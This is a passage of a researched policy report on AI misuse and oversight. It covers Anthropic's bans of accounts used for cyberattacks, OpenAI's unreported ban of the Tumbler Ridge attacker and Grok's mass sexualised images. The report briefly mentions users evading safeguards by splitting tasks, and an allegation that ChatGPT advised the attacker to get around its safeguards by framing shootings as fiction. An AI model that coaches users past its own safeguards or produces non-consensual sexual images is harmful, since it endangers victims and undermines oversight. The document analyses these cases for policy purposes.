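Graham's testimony was partly a reply to such doubts. He added the two-week figure and the grounds for blaming China, and conceded that the hackers had used no fundamentally new techniques. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified beside him, agreed that the methods might not be new but considered the automation and coordination a meaningful change.

Anthropic also had something to gain from the story. Graham used it to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China and for equipping defenders with AI models, which his company sells. This does not make the account false, but an agency with a right to inspect the logs could have checked the disputed percentage, the start date and the number of accounts without taking over the response.

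### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published in June 2026, covered a larger set of cases. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail to match the users' methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

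Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, because multiplication would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they accept that better detection may explain some of the increase.

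The espionage group received the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users used about as many, and several low-risk users used more. The group stood out because its software joined the techniques into a nearly continuous attack. A detection system that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked the most dangerous user in the study as fairly ordinary.

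Anthropic has since added safeguards to its most capable models that block some prohibited requests as they arrive. For attacks that the safeguards recognize, detection, decision and action happen in a single step. The safeguards will sometimes block defenders too, so Anthropic handles riskier requests that could help either attackers or defenders through a programme for verified security professionals.

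The study does not report how long any of the 832 users had been active before Anthropic banned them. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), also gives a misleading date for the best-known case, the espionage campaign. It says the company disrupted the campaign in November 2025, but that was when Anthropic published its account of the campaign. The ten days of bans had started in mid-September.

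### How long other operations ran

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 gives durations for some operations but no overall figure. Several operations used stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid account. Others were attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training rival models on its answers. The table lists these durations alongside that of the espionage case.

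| Operation | Reported or implied time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Up to two weeks, then ten days | First confirmed attack to detection, then investigation and bans |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | About three weeks | Attacks using one stolen key |
| Lone hacktivist in Europe | One month | A campaign run entirely on stolen keys |
| Hackers in Changsha, China | About a month or more | A search for software flaws, from its output in a single month |
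| Attacks on about thirty AI companies | About four days | One campaign by a Russian-speaking criminal |
| Bird-flu researcher | Several weeks | Conversations with Claude |
| Reseller used by a poxvirus researcher | A matter of days | Tens of thousands of messages from over a dozen customers |
| Commercial fake-news network | At least eleven weeks | Coordinated posts on 11 September 2025 to the start of the period covered |
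| Russian drone-swarm developers | At most three and a half months | Mid-May 2026 to the end of the period covered |
| Dating-app fraud | Two weeks | Period in which Anthropic counted fake personas |
| Copying by Alibaba and Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Periods in which Anthropic counted exchanges |
| Copying by DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi | 14, 17 and 20 days | Periods in which Anthropic counted exchanges |

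An average of these figures would mean little because some cover a whole campaign, some cover only part of one, and the last three rows show how long Anthropic counted activity, which may have begun earlier. Still, the longer campaigns commonly lasted for weeks. Anthropic says it stopped the fake-news network "early", meaning before the network had built a real audience, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles.

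Break-ins can happen much faster than investigations. In one ShinyHunters case, the criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that in another case they took more than 2,100 access tokens from some 40 organizations in about 34 hours. An investigation that starts after a week can protect only later victims. Only a refusal by the model or an automatic block comes soon enough to protect the first ones, and neither is reliable. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller tasks.

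Bans do not always last, either. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and later used more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to another. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban stopped further development but not the surveillance. When someone misuses a stolen key, the activity appears under the name of an innocent customer, who may lose service when the developer cuts off the key.

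The platform for researchers also shows the limits of a developer's knowledge. Anthropic first noticed it when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help in designing vaccines, but the application said it would be done at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic had enough evidence to ban the accounts, and it passed its findings to government authorities, but finding out what the institute intended was a job for an intelligence service.

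## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker: an account banned, the police not told

OpenAI faced a similar limit in June 2025, when it had to judge whether a ChatGPT user in Canada might shoot people. Its staff could read what she had typed but could not check whether she had a gun. They banned her account and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself.

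### June 2025 to February 2026

The user had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. After the automated flag and human review, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some read the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided against it.

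After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only when her name became public after the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, acknowledged this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it had missed her.

The attack began at her home, where she killed her mother and younger half-brother. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

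Closing an account may stop hackers who rely on the model to run their attack, but a school shooter does not need ChatGPT to fire a gun, so the ban could at most deprive the Tumbler Ridge attacker of advice. Of the steps open to OpenAI, only a referral to the police could have led anyone to visit her. Speed is a developer's great advantage over an agency, but it mattered little here because about eight months passed between the ban and the attack. An outside panel could have spent a month on the file and still finished months before the attack.

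### Breaking the rules and being dangerous

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge both whether the user had broken the rules and whether she was dangerous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how trained staff now read a flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Staff investigate the most worrying cases further, rating the risk using structured criteria.

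OpenAI was well placed to make the first judgment. It wrote the rules and had the conversations, and a user it banned by mistake could appeal. The second judgment was a prediction about what someone would do away from the computer, and OpenAI lacked most of the evidence for that. The police may know of weapons in a house or earlier calls to it, a doctor may know of an illness, and a school may know of threats. The Decoder also reports that the user had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. Neither OpenAI nor Roblox could see what the user did on the other's platform.

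A referral is one way to bring such pieces together. OpenAI required signs of credible and imminent planning before making one, so it tried to decide whether the user was dangerous before asking anyone who could check. It could have treated a referral as a request for the police to check. That might not have changed the outcome, since nobody knows what the police would have found in June 2025 or whether they would have had grounds to act.

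### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI has described its threshold for referring users to the police in several ways. In 2025 the company said it might refer users who posed an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Noor Al-Sibai of the technology site Futurism reported that many people were furious to learn that OpenAI scanned their conversations and might pass them to the police. After the attack, O'Leary wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", while The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted the company as requiring a "credible or imminent plan".

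A convincing plan for an attack next year would meet the test if it were worded with "or", but not with "and". On a strict reading of "and", a plan made in June for an attack in February would fail, however convincing it was.

The privacy case for a high threshold is that people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect to be reported to the police. They describe anger, obsessions and violent fantasies, and some of them are writing fiction or looking for help. Those who stop talking may include people the chatbot might have steered towards a doctor. A report can also do harm by itself, and The Standard gives this as OpenAI's reason for alerting the authorities only when a risk is imminent.

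In a Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to Rijo, the authorities held the man for 54 days and released him in August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over his questions without ChatGPT's answers. The referral may have saved a child's life or cost an innocent man nearly two months of freedom. Investigators need both the questions and the answers to judge such a conversation.

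Supporters of a lower threshold can point out that an attacker may never type the target, the weapon and the date. A needless police visit also does much less harm than a school shooting. But when attackers are rare, even an accurate system produces many needless visits.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service has 10 million users and that 100 of them are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 of the 100. It also flags one in a thousand of the harmless users, or about 10,000 people. The share of flagged users who are planning an attack is then

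90 / (90 + 10,000) = 0.9%

or about one in 112. The software is right about 99.9% of harmless users, but there are so many of them that its few mistakes far outnumber its successes.

Reviewers can reduce the false alarms by reading the flagged conversations. Suppose they report 80% of the flagged attackers and 2% of the flagged harmless people under a broad threshold, and 30% and 0.1% under a strict one that covers only users who describe an imminent plan.

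| Whom the company reports | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Correct reports | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the software flags | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 | 10 |
| Anyone who seems dangerous to a reviewer | 72 | 200 | About 1 in 4 | 28 |
| Only users with an imminent plan | 27 | 10 | About 3 in 4 | 73 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the broad one means reporting 45 more attackers and 190 more harmless people, or about four harmless people for each additional attacker. Reporting everyone the software flags would add another 18 attackers, along with more than 500 harmless people for each.

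Someone who would accept 100 needless police visits to prevent one attack, and who expects the police to prevent half of the attacks they hear about, should tolerate up to 50 needless visits for each attacker reported. That person would choose the broad threshold but reject automatic reporting. This choice depends on the reviewers' skill and on whether the police have time to follow up. Ten thousand reports would probably leave the police less able to act on any one of them.

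The false-alarm argument is therefore a strong reason not to report everything that software flags, but a much weaker defence of the decision in June 2025. By then, software had flagged the account and human reviewers had assessed it, several of them with alarm. Such an account is much more likely to belong to someone dangerous than a typical ChatGPT account is.

### What OpenAI changed

Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February 2026. In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds that OpenAI's software uses to flag violence. ChatGPT would also direct users in distress to local help.

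OpenAI had already made the most important change, which was to its referral criteria. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago". Under the revised criteria, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to consider the risk imminent. She said OpenAI would refer the attacker's account if it discovered the account today.

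OpenAI made this statement after the attack, when everyone knew which account mattered, so it is weak evidence of how well the new criteria identify dangerous users in advance. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before 10 February, as "several months" suggests, it could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned for violence. The letter mentions no such review. Rechecking old bans whenever the threshold changes would add a safeguard for little extra work, because the company has already found the accounts.

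OpenAI has since announced other measures. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

The only recent figure on referrals is a total of more than 200 for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or which countries received them. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share were false alarms. The first of OpenAI's planned safety reports will cover July to December 2026, but the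 company has not promised to include referrals by country.

### A bill that would require disclosure

The main legislative response is the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on 10 June. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on social media and chatbot companies. Chatbot companies would have to act "responsibly" and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

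But the bill would not require companies to report dangerous users. According to the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, they would have to disclose how often they alert the police to serious risks and describe any protocol they have for doing so. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* also distinguishes publishing a policy from having a duty to act. Banks, by contrast, are legally required to report suspicious transactions. The new commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

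Disclosing the number of referrals would supply the baseline that OpenAI's figure lacks and let outsiders compare companies. But it would not have exposed OpenAI's June 2025 decision, because the company made no referral. It would be more useful to know how often investigators recommended a referral and managers declined.

An Epoch Times article argues that the bill's duties are vague and its fines large, which would push companies to do more than the law requires, at the expense of users' privacy. British Columbia, by contrast, wanted a stronger law. In September its attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

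Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant C-34, then still a proposal, or a separate law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). Until Parliament acts or a court finds an existing duty to report, OpenAI decides under its own policy which Canadian users to report to the police.

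### What the lawsuits allege

The seven suits filed in April 2026 accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, students, teachers and others from the school filed thirty more suits with similar claims in a federal court in San Francisco. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province later filed its own suit, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

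The September complaints contain a new allegation about who made the decision not to tell the police. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but the global affairs team overruled them. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads that team, which handles public relations. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or a subordinate made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The phrase is a legal term for something plaintiffs believe but do not know at first hand.

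Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. The statement Bond quotes does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged the attacker's account, had people review it, banned it and did not refer it to the police, and that the attacker had a second account. The Wall Street Journal reported the staff debate, and people suing the company claim that public-relations executives overruled the investigators. If that claim is true, the decision was biased, and an outside panel would be a good remedy. If investigators and lawyers honestly misjudged thin evidence, a panel that read the same conversations might have made the same mistake, unless it could also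 consult police or medical records. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, sees a conflict of interest regardless of who made the decision, because the people who examine the safety systems also profit from the product.

*OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers first argued, in September, that the cases belonged in British Columbia. On 7 December the company also argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI contrasted itself with a psychotherapist, who has a special duty to warn when a patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person.

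The contrast has some merit, since a therapist has professional training and knows the patient. But OpenAI's revised criteria go beyond the therapist's duty as the company describes it, because they do not require the user to mention a target. OpenAI now voluntarily follows a practice that it says the law did not require, and Altman has apologized for not alerting the police about the banned account. Neither fact proves that the company had a legal duty to alert them in June 2025.

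OpenAI also defended ChatGPT's behaviour, saying the chatbot refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures suggest that the model often detected requests it should not fulfil, which makes it harder to understand why the second account escaped notice. However, some of the refusals may have come from the first account or had nothing to do with violence. According to OpenAI, the attacker disliked updates made in autumn 2025 and said she would use another AI model, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. If so, stricter safeguards may have sent her to a competitor that had no record of her history.

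The magazine Mother Jones has published a less favourable account. According to the Canadian Press, it reported that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The court records may settle some of this. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the conversations secret, noting that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for that. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly on 8 December with narrow redactions, and postponed deciding how to treat the complete chat logs. The logs could show what the reviewers were able to read in June 2025, but showing who made the decision and why would require OpenAI's internal records.

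## xAI and sexualised images made with Grok: regulators press a developer to act

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced misuse that anyone could see, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had to predict what a stranger would do away from the computer. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns. Around New Year 2026, users gave Grok photographs of women and children with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures as public replies. xAI could change the tool. Regulators needed little expertise to recognize the harm, but they had to get the company to act or cut off its service themselves. The case tests whether a developer is willing to respond and how quickly an agency can make it do so.

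### Eight days to the first restriction

Journalists had reported as early as May 2025 that people were using Grok to undress women in images. The practice increased sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days.

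Press reports of the new wave appeared in India the same day. On 2 January, Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny over sexualized images* (2026) described more than 20 cases and said French ministers had reported Grok's content to prosecutors. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) reported that one victim had seen users asking Grok to strip her to a bikini and had assumed it would refuse.

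xAI's first reply to reporters was "Legacy Media Lies". Some coverage quoted Grok instead. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, cited a post from the chatbot about "lapses in safeguards" and urgent fixes. Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* pointed out that another such post, an apology for a picture of two young girls, was text that Grok had generated because a user asked for it. Neither post is good evidence of what xAI's staff knew or planned.

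On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but anyone could still use X's separate editing button and Grok's own app and website. On 14 January, X said it would no longer let anyone ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and website still made sexual content in private.

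The table counts days from 31 December, when the surge began.

| Day | Who acted | Step | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | French ministers | Reported Grok's content to prosecutors | None on access |
| 5 | Ofcom, the British regulator | Demanded an explanation from X by day 9 | None on access |
| 8 | X | Limited the account's image tool to paying users | Far fewer images on X |
| 10 | Indonesia | Blocked Grok | No access for 22 days |
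| 11 | Malaysia | Blocked Grok | No access for 12 days |
| 12 | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation | None on access |
| 14 | California's attorney general | Announced an investigation | None on access |
| 14 | X | Barred requests for real people in revealing clothing | Few new bikini images from Grok's account |
| 16 | Philippines | Blocked Grok | No access for 5 days |
| 23 | 35 US state attorneys general | Called on xAI to stop the deepfakes | None on access |
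| 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation | None on access |

X was therefore the first to take an effective step, but eight days is slow for a company that only had to change its own settings. The delay was six days if counted from the Reuters report, or eight months if counted from the first press reports in May 2025.

### How many images

The published estimates differ mainly because they count different things. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, mostly before the surge. Of these, 53% showed people wearing very little, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

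Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January. One AI model identified the images containing women, a second classified those as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, which implies at least 1.8 million such images over the nine days that X waited, or about 200,000 a day.

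The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online abuse, used a broader definition that included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center found 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images met this definition, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made over eleven days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rate as roughly 190 a minute.

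The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, so the estimate for the whole period is

101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The central estimate of 23,000 is based on 101 cases, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could move it further. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the evidence when it describes the total as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, because the true number could be lower and some pictures of children in swimwear may not meet the legal definition.

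None of these studies could measure consent, and some users, like Musk, wanted pictures of themselves. The studies also left out images that people made privately in the app or on the website, so they do not give the total for Grok.

### What a national block can do

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within days because a block doesn't require xAI's cooperation or a long inquiry into its conduct. The Philippines announced its plan on 15 January and blocked Grok the next day, citing its laws on child pornography and cybercrime. It restored access on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove specific tools.

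Blocking Grok, however, also cut off everyone who used it for homework or translation, a large wrongful restriction that lasted between five days and three weeks. A block also protected people only from users inside the country, so someone in London could still alter a photograph of a woman in Jakarta.

A short block does less damage if it turns out to be a mistake, and the prospect of restored access gives the developer a reason to negotiate. A government with a small market has less to offer in that negotiation, and a block would do more harm in a country where many people depend on the service.

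### Ofcom's slow route

Britain left Grok available while Ofcom investigated X under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires online services to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom acted quickly for a public body that has to follow a legal process. It contacted X on 5 January, received a reply by its 9 January deadline and opened the investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

The next steps take longer because Ofcom has to judge the company's precautions rather than individual pictures. It must decide whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took appropriate steps to prevent it and removed it swiftly. This requires evidence from inside the company, so Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. In February it also announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts during February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert,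 which tracks regulation.

If Ofcom finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. It can then order changes and fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing violation, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

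Ofcom warned in February that such investigations typically take months. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open after nine months, with no provisional notice issued. By then Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It set aside the duties to protect children from pornography after X fixed a flaw that let unverified accounts see some restricted material. That flaw was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom promised a further update before the end of the year.

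The Act covers pictures that users share with one another on X, but generally not pictures that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service, so users who moved from X to the app were largely outside the investigation. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had complied with the rules on age checks for pornography, so Digital Policy Alert's summary that Ofcom found xAI outside its jurisdiction is too broad.

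Ofcom has since suggested how Parliament could speed up the process. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that an interim court order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths, 2026). He proposes letting Ofcom apply on the basis of suspicion when there is an urgent risk of serious harm. Because courts would still be slow, he also suggests letting Ofcom require interim action from a company directly, with safeguards. Ofcom could have used such a power in the first week of January, when hundreds of thousands of new images were appearing every day. The power could sometimes restrict a lawful service on thin evidence, so it would need a short time limit and a quick appeal.

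### Where the other investigations stand

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report such risks themselves. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, so a regulator relying on them would have had no warning. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

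The Commission's case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok's image tools violated Canadian privacy law. Britain's data protection authority opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. French police searched X's Paris offices the same day as part of a criminal investigation. After Musk failed to attend a hearing in April, prosecutors said that investigation would continue. Private plaintiffs and the city of Baltimore have sued xAI separately from California's investigation.

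Regulators faced political pressure in both directions. Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, called the images disgraceful and wanted "all options" considered, while an American congresswoman threatened Britain with sanctions if it banned X. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has also joined Musk's challenge to a €120 million European fine on X. That fine concerns transparency rules, not Grok. The Commission has reason to expect retaliation if it rules against X, but nothing published so far proves that American pressure delayed the Grok case.

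Meanwhile, the EU passed a more specific law. Its ban on AI-generated sexual content made without consent began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) found that most of the biggest "nudifier" websites were still accessible in at least two EU countries that day. The Commission was also asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026), which treats those companies as gatekeepers for other firms' AI tools.

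### Why X acted

X has placed the responsibility on users. In early January, a spokesperson said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, including permanent suspension. The company later declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and he accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

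Suspending users is a reasonable response to a few offenders, but it works badly when a tool produces millions of images, because each ban comes after the image is public. The comparison with uploading is also weak, since an uploader already has the image, whereas Grok made it and posted it. Musk's denial covers only nudity, but much of the complaint was about children in bikinis or transparent clothing.

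The timing is consistent with regulators forcing the change, but timing alone cannot separate their influence from that of bad publicity. X introduced its first limit three days after Ofcom's demand and one day before the deadline. It introduced the wider restriction two days after Ofcom opened its case and within days of two national blocks. By then, X had also faced two weeks of bad publicity.

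The publicity also benefited X. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to tolerate a scandal that attracts it, and this kind of distorted incentive can outweigh a developer's better information. X nevertheless restricted the tool two days later, so it must have expected that leaving it unrestricted would do the company more harm than good.

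App stores could have imposed such a cost by removing X and Grok from most phones. Three US senators and a coalition of campaigners asked Apple and Google to do so, but the campaigners delivered their letters on 15 January, a day after the wider restriction. Conger and colleagues mention no advertiser in their account of X's decisions. The influence of advertisers and regulators can overlap, because a British court can order advertisers to leave a platform.

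X limited what Grok posted in public and left the private app largely alone. This could reflect either legal pressure or public outrage, because British law covers the public posts much more fully and those posts also caused most of the outrage. The Philippine block is better evidence of official influence, because xAI made specific promises after losing access and regained it within five days. Regulators elsewhere had not yet issued a ruling, but the prospect of action probably added to the pressure.

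The changes did not end the misuse. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In March, xAI limited the image generator in its app and on its website to paying subscribers, but in June journalists still found sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok.

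Understaffing may explain some of this. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. A team that small could hardly have reviewed every complaint. But xAI decided how many people to hire, and limiting the tool on 8 January did not require reviewing complaints.

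## Financial regulators: suspicious-transaction reports and trading halts

American banks monitor millions of customers for the few who are committing crimes, much as a developer's trust-and-safety team does. Each bank decides how many people to hire for this work, as xAI did, but the law specifies when a bank must report a customer, and inspectors can check how thoroughly it monitors customers. Stock exchanges respond to a different danger, panic selling, by halting trading within seconds under rules that they and their regulator set years earlier.

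### What a bank must report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, US banks send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the law, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose the bank can find. This threshold for reporting is much lower than the one OpenAI set for itself in 2025. US drug distributors have a similar duty to report suspicious orders.

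The bank has 30 days to file its report after it first detects the suspicious facts, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. In urgent cases, such as ongoing money laundering, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The deadline runs from detection, so it never starts for a bank that doesn't look for suspicious transactions.

The bank must not tell the customer about the report, because a suspect who knew of it could move the money. The law also protects the bank and its staff from lawsuits over reporting, which removes one reason not to report. The secrecy harms innocent customers, who cannot contest a report they never hear about. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other agencies in September, tries to reduce that harm. It explains that a bank may discuss the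 transactions with the customer and say it is closing an account over suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal the report. An AI developer could likewise tell a banned user the reason for the ban without saying whether it had called the police.

A suspicious-transaction report does not stop a payment or close an account. The bank makes those decisions without waiting for FinCEN. FinCEN has a faster procedure for stolen money already on its way abroad, in which it asks foreign counterparts to help freeze the funds. Victims reported $362.6 million through it in fiscal year 2025, and partners froze about half, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

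### What FinCEN sees and a bank does not

A launderer can spread money over ten banks so that each account looks ordinary. FinCEN receives reports from all ten, and from casinos, money-transfer shops and brokers. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send it at least one type of report.

Human smuggling cases show the benefit of FinCEN seeing reports from different kinds of institutions. The law firm Orrick (2026) summarizes a FinCEN analysis in which banks and similar institutions filed about 3% of the reports but accounted for 61% of the money. Neither their reports nor the others alone would reveal both most of the cases and most of the money. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes another analysis, in which FinCEN linked 33,904 reports to overseas investment scams involving about $12.7 billion.

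Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, FinCEN can also ask thousands of institutions whether they have dealt with a suspect, at the request of an investigator with credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal 2025 it passed on 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organizations and received 64,259 positive answers, or about nine per subject. Banks may also share suspicions with one another, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so.

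AI developers report child-abuse material to a common clearing house, NCMEC, but have no equivalent for reports of hacking or planned violence. OpenAI's warning to Anthropic about a political campaign in Kenya was voluntary. A system like section 314(a) may suit AI better than mass reporting, because it starts with a suspect and leaves everyone else's records with the companies that hold them.

### How many reports anyone uses

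Institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Banks and credit unions file just over half of the total, according to the calendar-year count in Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

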